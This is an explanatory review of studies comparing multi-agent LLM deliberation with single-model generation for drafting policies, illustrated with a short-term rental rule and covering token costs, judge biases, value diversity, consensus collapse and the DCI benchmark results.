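# Multi-agent deliberation versus single-model generation for policy drafting: what comparative studies have measured

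## Two ways to draft a policy with language models

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a written instruction, called a prompt. Someone who needs a policy, such as a school's rules on phones or a municipal by-law, can use language models to draft it in two ways. The first is to prompt a model once and use its reply. The second, which researchers call multi-agent deliberation, is to have several agents work on the same draft. An agent is a language model running under its own instructions, and the agents in a group are often copies of the same model. Each agent has its own priorities, and some criticise the draft while another rewrites it, until a fixed rule ends the exchange.

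Much of the interest in using groups of models goes back to an early claim that debate between models improves their answers to questions that have a correct answer. Policy drafting has no correct answer, so people hope instead that a draft that has faced objections from several sides will neglect fewer of the people it affects. This is hard to test because using a group differs from using a single prompt in several ways at once.

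### One call, or eleven

Suppose a city wants a rule on short-term rentals, which are flats that owners let to visitors by the night. In single-model generation, an official calls the model once, with a prompt that sets out the housing situation, the council's powers and the required length. The model replies with a draft that requires hosts to register, bars anyone from letting a flat for more than 90 nights a year, and fines offenders.

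The group starts from the same draft. Four more agents read it, each with a value profile, the priorities it must reason from. The tenants' agent objects that 90 nights of tourist prices may still pay better than a year's lease. The hosts' agent objects that the cap also hits people who let a spare room. The neighbours' agent says that nobody answers the phone at two in the morning, and the city inspectors' agent says that inspectors cannot count nights without the booking platforms' data. Each of these is a critique, which objects to a particular part of the draft and ideally proposes a change. A drafting agent then reads all four and writes a revision, which might exempt spare rooms, lower the cap for whole flats, require a local contact and oblige platforms to report bookings. The critics read the new version and object again, and the drafting agent revises once more.

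The first draft takes one call, and each of the two rounds takes four calls for critiques and one for a revision. The total is 1 + 2 × (4 + 1) = 11 calls, compared with one for single-model generation.

The simplest closing rule is to stop after two rounds. *From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) describes a more elaborate rule, in which the agents score the surviving options after each round and stop if one option leads by a set margin, has majority backing, or faces no fatal objection. If the agents reach the round limit without meeting any of these conditions, the system forces a decision, starting with the option that wins the most head-to-head comparisons. It also attaches a minority report that records the losing positions and the reasons for them.

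Value profiles also vary. Sela (2026), in *Preserving Disagreement*, gives each agent the name of a perspective, such as "Security Focus", a short definition of it, and an instruction to rank policy options by how well they fit. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, build profiles from real people's answers to a 57-item questionnaire, which scores each of 19 basic values relative to the person's own average. The prompt can then list all 19 with a priority label for each, or name only those that matter to the question. For the shorter version, the researchers multiply each score by the value's relevance to the question (0, 0.5 or 1) and keep the two highest products. A resident who scores 1.1 on tradition and 0.8 on personal security would get products of 0 and 0.8 if the rental rule bears only on security, so tradition would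 drop out. Poole and Jahanbakhsh use these profiles to steer one model's advice to one person, but a designer could also give them to the members of a group.

### What "single model" can mean

Papers in this field use "single model" to mean quite different things. Sela's "homogeneous single-model baseline" is a homogeneous group, with debaters and seven evaluators, in which every agent runs on the same underlying model. If the rental group were built this way, its agents would still make eleven calls and exchange critiques, whereas single-model generation uses one call with no exchange.

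*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) formally defines an agent as a base model with a set of instructions and a set of tools. A group is homogeneous if all its agents use the same base model and heterogeneous if they use more than one. The difference matters for policy work because copies of one model may agree merely because they are copies, which is one source of what Sela calls artificial consensus.

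The same paper also uses "single agent" in a third sense, where one model plays every part in turn within one conversation. Under fairly strict conditions (tools that always behave the same way, turns that depend only on the visible text, and the same randomness in both systems), this produces the same distribution of transcripts as separate agents would. It can also take less computation, because the model doesn't have to reprocess the earlier text at each turn. But the model still writes all the critiques and revisions. If this kind of "single agent" performs as well as a group, we learn that one conversation can carry out the group's procedure, but not whether one prompt would have been enough.

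### Control arms and the token budget

Readers might prefer the group's rental rule to the single model's for several reasons. A study needs a separate control arm, meaning an alternative procedure on the same task, to rule out each one.

| Control arm | In the rental example | Explanation of a gain that it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | One call, one draft | The model would have written as good a rule unaided |
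| Independent samples, best chosen | The same prompt several times; a person or a further call picks one draft | The group simply had more attempts |
| Voting | The four agents decide separately and a count or a judge settles it | Different profiles were enough, with no exchange |
| Unstructured debate | The agents exchange free-form messages, with no set phases | Any conversation would have worked as well |

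Voting has to be adapted for policy texts because two drafts hardly ever match word for word, so there is no majority to count. The agents can vote on single provisions (such as a cap of 60, 90 or 120 nights), or a model can pick among whole drafts, as in Prakash's voting arm. The second method is close to choosing the best of several samples, and researchers learn something extra from it only if the voters have different profiles.

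With direct prompting, the single model should get the same facts and the same four profiles as the group. If only the group's prompts mention sleepless neighbours, for example, the group's draft may be better just because the group had more information.

Multi-agent deliberation also uses many more tokens than single-model generation. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that models process, and a system's token budget is the number it reads and writes to produce its result. As an invented but plausible example, suppose the brief is 500 tokens, a draft 1,500, a value profile 100 and a critique 300. Single-model generation then uses 2,000 tokens. Each critic reads the brief, its profile and the draft and writes a critique, which takes 2,400 tokens, or 9,600 for four critics. The reviser reads the brief, the draft and the four critiques, which total 3,200 tokens, and writes 1,500. One round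 therefore uses 14,300 tokens, and the whole process, a first draft and two rounds, uses 30,600. The process makes eleven times as many calls as single-model generation and uses about fifteen times as many tokens.

An unequal budget confounds the comparison because extra computation can improve a model's output even without any exchange between models. To control for this, Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, fix a budget of "thinking" tokens, the text a model writes while it works towards an answer. Their single model may use the whole budget in one call, while two debaters have to share it. The budget excludes prompts and final answers. In the rental example, more than three quarters of the group's tokens are text the models read, so two systems could use the same number of thinking tokens and still differ widely in total tokens.

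*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) counts every token a system reads or writes. It proposes a baseline suited to free text, in which a model call reads several independent drafts and picks one or merges them, with the same total tokens as the group. With the sizes above, eight drafts and a short verdict use 28,600 tokens, and nine drafts with a verdict use 32,100. The right number of drafts depends on the claim being tested. A claim that the group does better needs a baseline with at least as many tokens as the group, which means nine drafts. Eight drafts are enough to reject that claim if they do as well as the group, because they use no more tokens than it does.

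Groups in which every agent reads every other agent's work use still more tokens. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula, a debate among K agents over T rounds uses as many tokens as KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r single drafts, where r is the share of a call's tokens that the model writes. If four agents each write a full rental rule and then rewrite it after reading the other three, they make eight calls. With r at 0.75, they use as many tokens as seventeen single drafts.

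Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a theoretical reason for these requirements, proving that when every agent reads the same material, their messages cannot add information about the correct answer. The messages can add computation, but so can drawing more samples. The proof does not apply when agents hold different facts, for example if only the tenants' agent has the vacancy survey. It also assumes that a correct answer exists, so it is at most suggestive for a rental rule.

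### Alignment, fairness and reasoning quality

The meaning of "better" also depends on whose values a policy ought to express. Alignment is the match between those values and the ones the policy does express. Poole and Jahanbakhsh take one person's profile as the target and compare the order of priorities in the model's reply with the order in the profile. A city has no single profile, so its rule might follow the priorities of the council, the average resident, or the people the rule burdens most.

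Fairness concerns how the rule treats each party. Suppose hosts, hotels, neighbours and tenants would rate one rule 9, 8, 7 and 2 out of 10, and all four would give another rule a 6. The first rule has the higher average, 6.5 against 6, so it would rank higher in a study that reports only averages, even though it serves tenants badly. Egalitarian welfare is the score of the party that a result serves worst, and on that measure the second rule is better, 6 against 2.

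Reasoning quality depends on whether the facts support the provisions, whether the text states the drawbacks of each choice, and whether an inspector could enforce the rule. Prakash's scoring sheet covers completeness, reasoning, risks, trade-offs and how easily someone could act on the result. A rule can score well on all five and still serve only hosts, which is why Poole and Jahanbakhsh score logical quality separately from value alignment.

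### Model judges

Human readers are slow and expensive, so researchers commonly use a model judge, a language model that scores or compares the outputs. With a rubric, the judge scores one draft on each criterion. Prakash uses a scale of 1 to 10 and hides from the judge which system wrote each draft. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two drafts and picks a winner or declares a tie. Tran and Kiela can also give their judge the correct answer. A rental rule has no correct answer, so the judge has to rely on its own standard of good policy.

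Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured the biases of five judge models from 2024 and 2025 when comparing answers that deserved a tie. A score of zero means no bias, and +1 means that the judge always picks the answer with the feature being tested. Formatting had the largest effect. Four of the five judges scored between +0.40 and +0.76 in favour of text with markup such as headings and lists over plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Scores for length ranged from +0.44 for Llama 3.3, which favoured longer answers, to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly favoured shorter ones. The order of the two answers had little effect, although it was a serious problem in older studies.

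These biases probably affect the two methods unequally. A draft that incorporates eight critiques is likely to be longer and have more headings than a first draft, so some judges may rate it higher because of its length.

Self-preference is a separate hazard, which *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. The bias can extend to a whole family of models, according to *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026). It should do little harm when every arm of a comparison runs on the same model, but it could decide the result when a group of different models competes with a single model from the judge's own family.

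Researchers can ask a model judge for each verdict twice, with the order of the answers reversed, count a disagreement as a tie, and require scores and step-by-step reasons. The best configuration in Soumik's tests, which did all of this, agreed with human preferences in 71% of comparisons on a general benchmark. Evidence on policy and legal texts is mixed. In *PolicyLLM* (2026), a model judge's scores for open-ended policy answers correlated at 0.87 with those of doctoral candidates in public policy who used the same rubric. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues had models take the entrance exam for the Polish chamber that hears procurement appeals, and the model judge often disagreed with the official examiners. Checks against human judgment can also be very small. For policy briefs, *Sci2Pol* (2025) relied on two human evaluators and ten cases per task. A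 judge that can tell good answers from bad ones may still fail to tell which of two competent drafts is better, as it usually must when researchers compare the two drafting methods.

### Three grades of evidence

A direct comparison runs a single model and a multi-agent group on the same tasks and scores both the same way. Prakash's study and Tran and Kiela's both do this. Only this kind of evidence can establish that a group was worth the extra compute, and its strength depends on the study's control arms and compute budget.

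A study that compares group designs with each other has no arm in which one model drafts alone. Sela, for instance, compares a group that uses a different model for each evaluator role with a group that runs on one model throughout. This comparison can help a city that has already decided to use a group choose which kind to build.

A prototype without a comparison shows that the eleven calls finish and produce a readable rule. Officials may like the rule, but they cannot tell whether a single prompt would have produced the same text.

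Each claim has its own grade because the same study can test reasoning quality against a single model but test fairness only between two groups. The word "baseline" in an abstract doesn't establish that the comparison was with a single model, as Sela's use of it shows.

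## Giving agents different values, and whether the differences last

Value profiles are worth their cost only if they change what the agents write. If the tenants' agent and the hosts' agent would both accept a 90-night cap whatever their instructions, the city has paid for eleven model calls to get a single opinion.

### Ways to assign a value

The simplest way to give agents different values is to add a line to the prompt, such as the one that tells Sela's "Security Focus" agents to put safety, stability and proven methods first. A stakeholder persona also gives the agent a position in the dispute, often with its own facts and an opening view. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) give each agent some of the facts of a case and a starting answer of yes or no. A designer can also run each agent on a different model. Developers use different training data and methods,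 so their models may favor different positions before they receive any instructions.

An agent may never take up the role in its prompt. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), agents with assigned characters draft constitutions, and one of them, the "Hegemon", is meant to be an adversary. On two models, the Hegemon agreed with the others during the debate. Its pre-debate proposals already looked just like cooperative ones, so social pressure can't explain the failure. The cause might be training. Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) simulate the formation of political coalitions in *Digital Pantheon* and argue that training for neutrality and helpfulness keeps models from sustaining partisan behaviour.

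Agents can also drift from their assigned roles. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews experiments in which models drifted from their instructions within as few as eight rounds of conversation, possibly because the instructions carry less weight as the conversation grows. Telling agents to debate may worsen the drift, according to an experiment cited in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026). The rental group stops after two rounds, but even in the first round, only 100 of the 2,100 tokens a critic reads are its profile.

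### Shared bias and debate capture

Sela uses the term "artificial consensus" for agents converging on the same option regardless of their assigned values. In policy work, this convergence hides the trade-offs that the group was supposed to bring out, whereas in arithmetic it may mean that the agents have found the answer. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) makes the related point that disagreement over a value-laden case may be a stable property of the case, and that a system would then have no reason to remove it.

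Sela names two causes. One is shared bias, the tendency of copies of one model to agree regardless of their prompts. The other is debate capture, in which an agent with a minority value reads the majority's arguments and abandons its position. If the tenants' agent supports the 90-night cap before it reads the other critiques, the cause is shared bias. If it starts by demanding 30 nights and drops the demand after reading the hosts' critique, that looks like capture. Using different models might reduce shared bias, but preventing capture calls for keeping the agents apart.

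The two causes are hard to separate, though, because a model's own leanings keep acting while the agents talk. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, had three copies of a model diagnose a disease over five rounds. Each agent gave a probability for each candidate disease, read one neighbour's answer and revised. If agents only averaged their views, no probability could ever rise above the highest opening one. With Llama 3.1 70B, the probability of the correct disease often did. The researchers therefore added an "anchor", a fixed belief b that pulls on each agent whatever its neighbour says:

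new view = x + α(neighbour's view − x) + β(b − x)

Suppose an agent gives a disease a probability of 0.30, its neighbour gives it 0.40, and the model's anchor is 0.90. With α at 0.2 and β at 0.34, the agent's new estimate is 0.30 + 0.02 + 0.204 = 0.524, which is higher than either agent's starting estimate. Most of the increase comes from the model's anchor, although an observer might attribute it to the neighbour's argument.

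The evidence for anchors varies by language model. On runs held out from the fitting, the anchor model explained 44% of the variance in Llama's changes of view, against about 5% for plain averaging. For Qwen3-32B, it did no better on average than plain averaging, and for gpt-oss-20b it did much worse. Diagnostic questions also have correct answers, so we can't infer from these results how strong an anchor would be on a housing question.

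Agreement in the transcript may also be superficial. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activations of agents that had given in to a majority on questions that require an intermediate fact. In three of four models, the activations still represented both the intermediate fact behind the agent's original answer and the one behind its peers' answer. Counting the agents that switched answers therefore doesn't separate those persuaded by the arguments from those that went along. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) accordingly measures what an agent says separately from the answer it holds.

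### The AI Council

Sela's AI Council tests whether running the agents on different models reduces artificial consensus. Three advocates first debate, each defending one fixed policy option. Each advocate writes a position paper, criticises the other two options based on its own value, and then answers criticisms of its own option. Seven evaluators, each with an assigned value, then read the whole debate and rank the three options, giving reasons. The evaluators don't see each other's output, so they can't sway one another, but the advocates' arguments could still sway them all.

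Sela used two questions, one on child welfare and one on housing. The child welfare options are an intensive programme to keep families together, placement outside the home, and standard practice with large caseloads. Sela expected the intensive programme to dominate because it gives families more resources. The housing options are strict rent control, looser zoning with incentives to build, and public housing paid for by new taxes, and none is obviously the best.

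For each question, Sela ran 25 deliberations with a homogeneous group, in which every agent used Mistral-7B, and 35 with a heterogeneous group, in which each of the seven evaluator roles used a different model. Across all questions, there were 120 deliberations. The models have 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and can run on a home computer.

The main measure is first-choice concentration, which rescales the largest bloc of first-choice votes so that a perfectly even split would score 0% and unanimity scores 100%. If m is the size of the largest bloc, N the number of evaluators and K the number of options, then

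concentration = (m − N/K) / (N − N/K)

With seven evaluators and three options, N/K is 7/3. Five votes for one option give (5 − 7/3) / (7 − 7/3) = (8/3) / (14/3) = 4/7, or 57.1%. The paper's printed formula rounds N/K down to 2, which would give 3/5, or 60%, but Sela's list of possible values (14.3%, 35.7%, 57.1%, 78.6% and 100%) fits only the unrounded version.

| | Homogeneous group | Heterogeneous group | Heterogeneous group, votes weighted by coherence |
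|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare: mean concentration | 70.9% | 46.1% | 40.8% |
| Child welfare: winners | Intensive programme in 25 of 25 runs | Intensive programme in 32 of 35 | Intensive programme in 29 of 35 |
| Housing: mean concentration | 46.0% | 22.9% | 26.6% |
| Housing: winners | Public housing in 23 of 25 runs | Rent control 15, public housing 12, looser zoning 3, ties 5 | Same first choices as without weights |

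Mixing the models lowered concentration on both questions (p < 0.001 for each). In votes, this means the average largest bloc shrank from about 5.6 evaluators to 4.5 on child welfare, and from about 4.5 to 3.4 on housing, so roughly one evaluator in seven left the largest bloc on each question. This changed which policy usually won on housing, but the expected favourite on child welfare still won almost every time.

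The homogeneous results probably reflect one model's preferences. In the heterogeneous group, Mistral-7B played only the Pragmatist, and it chose the intensive programme in 94% of runs and public housing in 91%, the same options that won almost every homogeneous run. This fits the shared-bias explanation very well, but it also means the size of the improvement depends on Sela's choice of Mistral-7B for the baseline. Copies of another model might have spread their votes more widely or more narrowly.

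A wider spread of votes also doesn't prove that the agents were following their values. Three of the seven evaluators had the same value, Security Focus, but ran on different models and behaved quite differently. On child welfare, the one on Gemma2-9B consistently backed established methods, while the one on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B often drifted into arguments about performance. Sela takes this as further evidence that using different models produces different behaviour. That only partly helps a city, because disagreement caused by the models' quirks is as artificial as agreement among copies of one model.

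### When the better-argued votes count for more

To check whether evaluators argued from their assigned values, Sela gave their reasoning and each value's name and definition to a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. The larger model, which did not receive the votes or the debate, scored each evaluator's coherence from 0 to 1. An evaluator normally gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and none to its third. The weighted version multiplied these points by the coherence score, so a first choice was worth 1.9 points from an evaluator scoring 0.95 and 1.22 points from one scoring 0.61. No evaluator changed its vote, so the changes in concentration must come from counting weighted votes, a step the printed formula leaves out.

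Weighting points by coherence reduced concentration from 46.1% to 40.8% on child welfare but raised it from 22.9% to 26.6% on housing. On child welfare, the Pragmatist almost always voted with the majority but had a mean coherence of only 0.59, so weighting reduced its influence and helped the dissenters. On housing, the agents with the two most coherent values, Performance Focus (0.95) and Risk Tolerance (0.86), both usually chose looser zoning, so weighting strengthened a single bloc. The weighted and unweighted points produced different winners in 19 of the 35 housing runs.

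Sela calls this a trade-off between fidelity and diversity. Rewarding agents that reason faithfully from their values also rewards the policies those agents prefer. If stronger models represent some of the values, those values gain influence for a reason unrelated to the public. For example, a rental group with an excellent model for hosts and a poor one for tenants would give hosts more influence. Sela suggests publishing the weighted and unweighted results side by side. The evidence for a general trade-off is still limited because it comes from two questions and one set of models, and the increase on housing was small.

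The coherence scores look fairly stable. A second judge, GPT-5.2, gave scores that correlated with Claude's at 0.74 on child welfare and 0.88 on housing. But both judges' scores may partly measure how closely an argument's vocabulary matches the definition of the value. Someone who defends a family programme on grounds of security will naturally write "stability" and "proven", which match the definition, whereas a security case for looser zoning is harder to express.

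Matching models to values beforehand also proved difficult. Sela assigned models to roles largely by counting how often they used words typical of each value. Mistral-7B's count for pragmatism was the highest, but its coherence was later the lowest or nearly the lowest. DeepSeek-R1-8B had the lowest count, for performance, and later the highest coherence. With only five values to compare, this pattern could be due to chance, but it is a reason to distrust keyword tests.

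Sela also looked at pairs of values expected to conflict, such as security and risk tolerance. Both evaluators in a pair argued coherently in 55.2% of cases on child welfare and 44.8% on housing. Sela treats only the agreements and disagreements in these cases as trustworthy. On child welfare, another 21% of pairs agreed while at least one evaluator argued incoherently, a possible sign of capture.

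### Small models that hold firm or give way entirely

The coherence check replaced three earlier designs in which evaluators reconsidered their votes. Those designs drew on the Delphi method, in which experts revise their judgments after anonymous feedback.

In one design, each evaluator read summaries of all the other evaluators' critiques. Many switched to whichever option nobody had criticised, often one that no evaluator had originally supported. Sela then showed each evaluator only the critique from its natural opponent, so that a security evaluator read only the case for taking risks. Even one relevant counter-argument led evaluators to reverse their votes, and a second round produced more reversals. In the last design, evaluators reread their own reasoning and checked it against their assigned value, and no vote changed in ten test runs.

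Sela concludes that models of about 8 billion parameters either keep their position entirely or give it up entirely, and never consider an objection and then reject it. This is a serious problem for the rental procedure, where agents have to weigh criticism and concede only the good points. Sela expects larger models to manage this, but did not test them. Giving agents more response options might also reveal shifts that counting changed votes would miss. The dialogue protocol in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), for example, lets an agent adapt its stance temporarily, or absorb parts of another agent's values while keeping its own core beliefs.

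Another option is to keep the stance outside the prompt. *Belief Engine* stores each agent's arguments in a structured memory and computes its stance by a fixed rule, with settings for how readily the agent takes up new evidence and how strongly it holds to its starting position. A designer can then trace a change of stance to particular evidence, which an ordinary transcript often doesn't allow.

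Sela believes that debate capture explains most of the consensus that remained in the heterogeneous groups. His evidence is that concentration stayed at 48.6%, within its earlier range, after he rewrote the child welfare options to make them equally appealing. That rules out the wording of the options as an explanation, but the models could still simply prefer intensive help for families. To test for capture, some evaluators would have to rank the options without reading the debate, and no arm of the study did that. Other research also complicates the idea of capture. According to Sela, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) found in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates* that consensus came from a mixture of inertia and conformity, and that the pattern varied with the model and the debate format.

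The AI Council's most important limit for policy drafting is that its agents don't draft anything. The evaluators rank three ready-made options, so the process can't produce a compromise such as exempting spare rooms from a cap. The advocates always defend the same options, and three of the seven votes go to security, so the winners partly reflect how Sela allocated the roles. The study also has no single-prompt arm. Sela argues that asking one large model many times would only produce variation around that model's own biases, but acknowledges that he didn't test this. One capable model asked to set out all seven viewpoints might have done as well.

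### Stance entropy: agents compared with people

Wan and colleagues used more capable models than Sela and let the agents read one another's answers. Their cases were 710 moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 1,044 news stories on contested public issues, each paired with a yes-or-no question. GPT-5 broke every case into individual facts, marked those that could change a reader's judgment as critical, and sorted the facts into four partial perspectives. Each agent received one perspective and an opening stance, then revised its view over three rounds. In the main tests, all the agents in a group ran on the same model, either GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5.

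Stance entropy measures how evenly a group divides between yes and no. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over the two sides, where p is the share of agents on each side. An even split scores 1, a three-to-one split scores 0.81, and unanimity scores 0. In the GPT-4.1 groups, entropy fell from round to round, and the agents' discussions had much lower entropy than human discussions.

Part of that gap comes from how the researchers chose the cases. They kept only Reddit cases that scored above 0.7 on a measure of disagreement, which raised the human figure. Unlike the agents, the people on Reddit also didn't have to rewrite their opinions over three rounds after reading those of a fixed group. The comparison does support the narrower claim that agents converge on questions where people remain divided.

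Wan and colleagues also put each question directly to the underlying model. The group's final majority matched the model's answer in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, the type of case and which agents could read which others. Two unrelated and evenly balanced sets of answers would match half the time, so in most settings the groups tended towards the model's answer, though they were far from always reaching it. This is consistent with shared bias, since the agents had started with different facts and opposing stances.

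One test does compare groups with a single model on quality. The researchers took 100 Reddit cases on which people almost all agreed and which a single model had judged correctly. The groups got 19.2% of them wrong. The test could not show groups doing better than the single model, because it left out every case the single model had misjudged. Each agent in a group also started with only some of the facts, while the single model had all of them.

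The groups lost facts as they converged. After three rounds, between 21.7% and 72.4% of the critical facts had disappeared from every agent's text. Some loss is natural, because the agents had to fit each new view into one paragraph. But when GPT-4.1 agents working alone revised their views of the news stories, they lost only 19.2% of the critical facts, compared with 67.8% when they all read one another's answers. For example, if the inspectors' agent points out that nobody can count nights without the platforms' data, that point may be gone by the last round even if no agent disputed it.

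Telling agents to be stubborn kept stance entropy much higher but made little difference to how many facts were retained. It is also a crude way to preserve a value, since a stubborn agent resists good objections as well as bad ones.

On the news stories, a group made up of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of the critical facts, while a group of three GPT versions kept 35.7%. Much of the mixed group's advantage may come from having fewer GPT agents. In fully connected discussions, groups running only on GPT-4.1 kept 32.2%, those on Gemini 64.8% and those on Qwen 71.5%. The mixed group came close to the average of these three and did worse than the all-Gemini and all-Qwen groups.

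### Diversity as a property of the whole group

In *Beyond Alignment*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure value diversity across the whole group of agents, because checking each agent against its profile can't reveal whether the group is too uniform. They told five agents to answer as typical people from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand, and gave them 223 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of values and beliefs.

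The distance between two agents is the square root of the summed squared differences between their answers, divided by its largest possible value. Suppose two agents answer three questions on a four-point scale, one with 1, 2 and 4 and the other with 1, 4 and 3. The differences are 0, 2 and 1, so the distance is √5 / √27, or 43 on a scale of 0 to 100. The group's diversity is the average distance over all pairs of agents.

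Xu and colleagues based the human reference on the most common answer to each question in each of the five countries, which gave a diversity of 44.07. They tested 18 models, each playing all five roles, and none reached that level. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 36.12, and newer models within a family were rarely the most diverse. Random variation between samples accounts for some of the models' measured diversity, so the real gap is probably wider. The human reference is also limited because it compares national majorities on a survey, not people discussing a policy. *Can LLMs deliberate?* comes closer to such a discussion by giving groups of agents topics from citizens' assemblies.

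Diversity had no clear relation to how well the agents matched their countries. The correlation across the 18 models was −0.12, but with so few models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.56 to 0.37. Agents on Grok 3 matched their countries relatively well but still gave very similar answers, so a designer who only tests each profile separately could miss that similarity.

Because the agents answered separately, Xu and colleagues could recombine their answers and score every possible assignment of the 18 models to the five countries, about 1.89 million. The most diverse mixture scored only 1.65 points higher than the closest single-model group. This gain looks small next to Sela's results, but much of the difference may come from the baselines. Sela compared a mixture with copies of one small model, while Xu and colleagues compared theirs with a single-model group that was already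 among the most diverse. A city considering paying for several models should first check how diverse the best single-model group is.

In a further test, each agent saw the other four agents' previous answers before answering again. Diversity fell in every group, by 1.27 points on average after one round, and no group recovered over five rounds. The best single-model group was already about 8 points below the human reference before any exchange, so most of the shortfall in this experiment was present from the start, as it was with the Hegemon. The agents exchanged only answers without their reasoning, and full arguments might have had a stronger effect.

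Adding agents doesn't solve the problem. As Xu and colleagues increased the number of countries from two to 19, the groups fell further behind the human reference. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found a small gain when agents proposed research ideas instead. Going from three agents to seven raised a score for the variety of proposals by 7.4%, from 3.09 to 3.32.

Xu and colleagues also tested a decision that resembles policy work. Two groups of agents, both running on Claude Opus 4.7, chose among 13 public projects in areas such as health, security and migration, with four votes per agent. The researchers picked the countries each group represented so that one group had the lowest diversity available and the other the highest. The low-diversity group concentrated its support on a few projects, while the high-diversity group spread it much more widely. The difference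 in countries alone could explain this result, and the agents voted without discussion.

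## Critique and revision against a single answer: quality and cost

Even if agents keep their assigned values, the group could write a worse rule than one model working alone. The early claim that debate improves answers came from Du and colleagues, who in 2023 had several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The copies made fewer mathematical and factual mistakes than a single copy did. Liang and colleagues then encouraged the debaters to think differently from one another, which made them less quick to give in. Many variants followed, and their designers often compared them only with direct prompting.

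Prakash's March 2026 test of a system called Deliberative Collective Intelligence (DCI) comes closer to policy drafting than most of this work. Ten of its tasks involve policy analysis, and a single model does the same tasks, which allows a direct comparison.

### Four roles and a forced decision

DCI gives each of its four agents a role. The Framer works out what the problem is, the Explorer looks for unusual options, the Challenger attacks hidden assumptions, and the Integrator pulls the discussion together. These roles are styles of thinking, not value profiles, and no agent argues for tenants or for hosts. The results are therefore evidence about critique and revision in general, and only indirectly about groups whose members want different things.

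For the rental rule, a session would run as follows:

1. Each agent privately submits its reading of the problem, its proposals and its concerns, so that the first speaker can't set the direction for everyone.
2. The system merges duplicate ideas and keeps at most five options.
3. The agents support or challenge each option. Every message carries one of 14 labels, such as "propose", "challenge", "bridge" or "update", and the system rejects a message that doesn't fit the format. A new option can still enter before the last round if it is clearly different, plausibly better and backed by evidence.
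4. The agents revise, merge or drop options until at most three remain.
5. They score the finalists, and the system checks whether one has won. If none has, the agents return to step 3 for a second and last round.

The total score of an option adds up, over all criteria and all agents,

w × s × c × e × f

where w is the weight of the criterion, s the agent's score for the option, c the agent's confidence, e the strength of its evidence, and f how well its role fits the criterion. Suppose there is one criterion with a weight of 1, and every agent fits it perfectly. The Challenger gives a 60-night cap 8 points and a permit auction 5, with a confidence of 0.9 and an evidence strength of 0.8. The Explorer gives the cap 4 and the auction 9, with 0.6 and 0.5. On plain points the auction wins by 14 to 12. With the weights, the Challenger's points count 0.72 each and the Explorer's only 0.30, so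 the cap wins by 6.96 to 6.30. A model's own report of how sure it is can therefore decide the policy, which resembles the problem with Sela's coherence weights.

The system had to force a decision in 51% of sessions. If head-to-head comparisons don't settle the choice, the system looks for the option with the smallest worst-case regret, then for one that is good enough under many conditions, and finally lets the Integrator choose between the top two. Every session ends with what Prakash calls a decision packet: the choice, the unresolved objections, the minority report, next steps, and the conditions for reopening the question.

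The one session that Prakash prints in detail is about a data pipeline for a team of four engineers. Its minority report preserves a design that the group had rejected as impractical. That is useful to an engineer, but the report doesn't identify who was on the losing side. A DCI minority report on the rental rule might preserve the permit auction without mentioning that tenants opposed it.

### Scores on 45 tasks

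Prakash ran DCI and four other methods on 45 tasks in seven areas. Every method used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a newer Gemini model scored the results. Thinking mode was off for at least the DCI agents. In the voting arm, four models answered separately and a judge picked one answer. Self-consistency normally means sampling one model several times and taking the most common answer, but here the system selected the best one.

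| | Tokens per task | All tasks (45) | Policy analysis (10) | Hidden profile (5) | Routine (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCI | 237,565 | 8.24 | 8.55 | 9.56 | 5.39 |
| Single model | 3,809 | 8.84 | 8.82 | 9.25 | 7.88 |
| Voting | 31,987 | 8.78 | 8.26 | 9.30 | 8.86 |
| Self-consistency | 21,249 | 8.65 | 8.97 | 9.08 | 8.96 |
| Unstructured debate | 9,458 | 7.75 | 8.03 | 9.03 | 8.58 |

The single model scored 0.60 points higher than DCI overall, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 1.06, and DCI used about 62 times as many tokens. Part of the gap comes from five routine tasks with an obvious right approach, where the agents invented tensions and the process produced overcomplicated answers. The single model still scored higher on the other 40 tasks, averaging about 8.96 to DCI's 8.60, as calculated from the scores by area.

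On policy analysis, the single model led by 0.27 and self-consistency led by 0.42. Prakash gives no confidence interval for policy tasks alone, and with only ten tasks, gaps of that size could easily be noise. Still, using 62 times the tokens produced no visible improvement on the tasks most like drafting a by-law.

DCI scored higher than unstructured debate, by 0.49 on all tasks (interval −0.10 to 1.12) and by 0.95 on the 40 non-routine tasks (interval 0.41 to 1.54). It also used 25 times as many tokens as the debate, although Prakash attributes the 0.95 to structure on the grounds that nothing else differed between the two groups. More than half of the 0.95 comes from software architecture, where the debaters did unusually badly (5.78 against DCI's 8.13). DCI's lead on policy alone was 0.52, while Prakash reports a lead of 1.44 for architecture and policy together.

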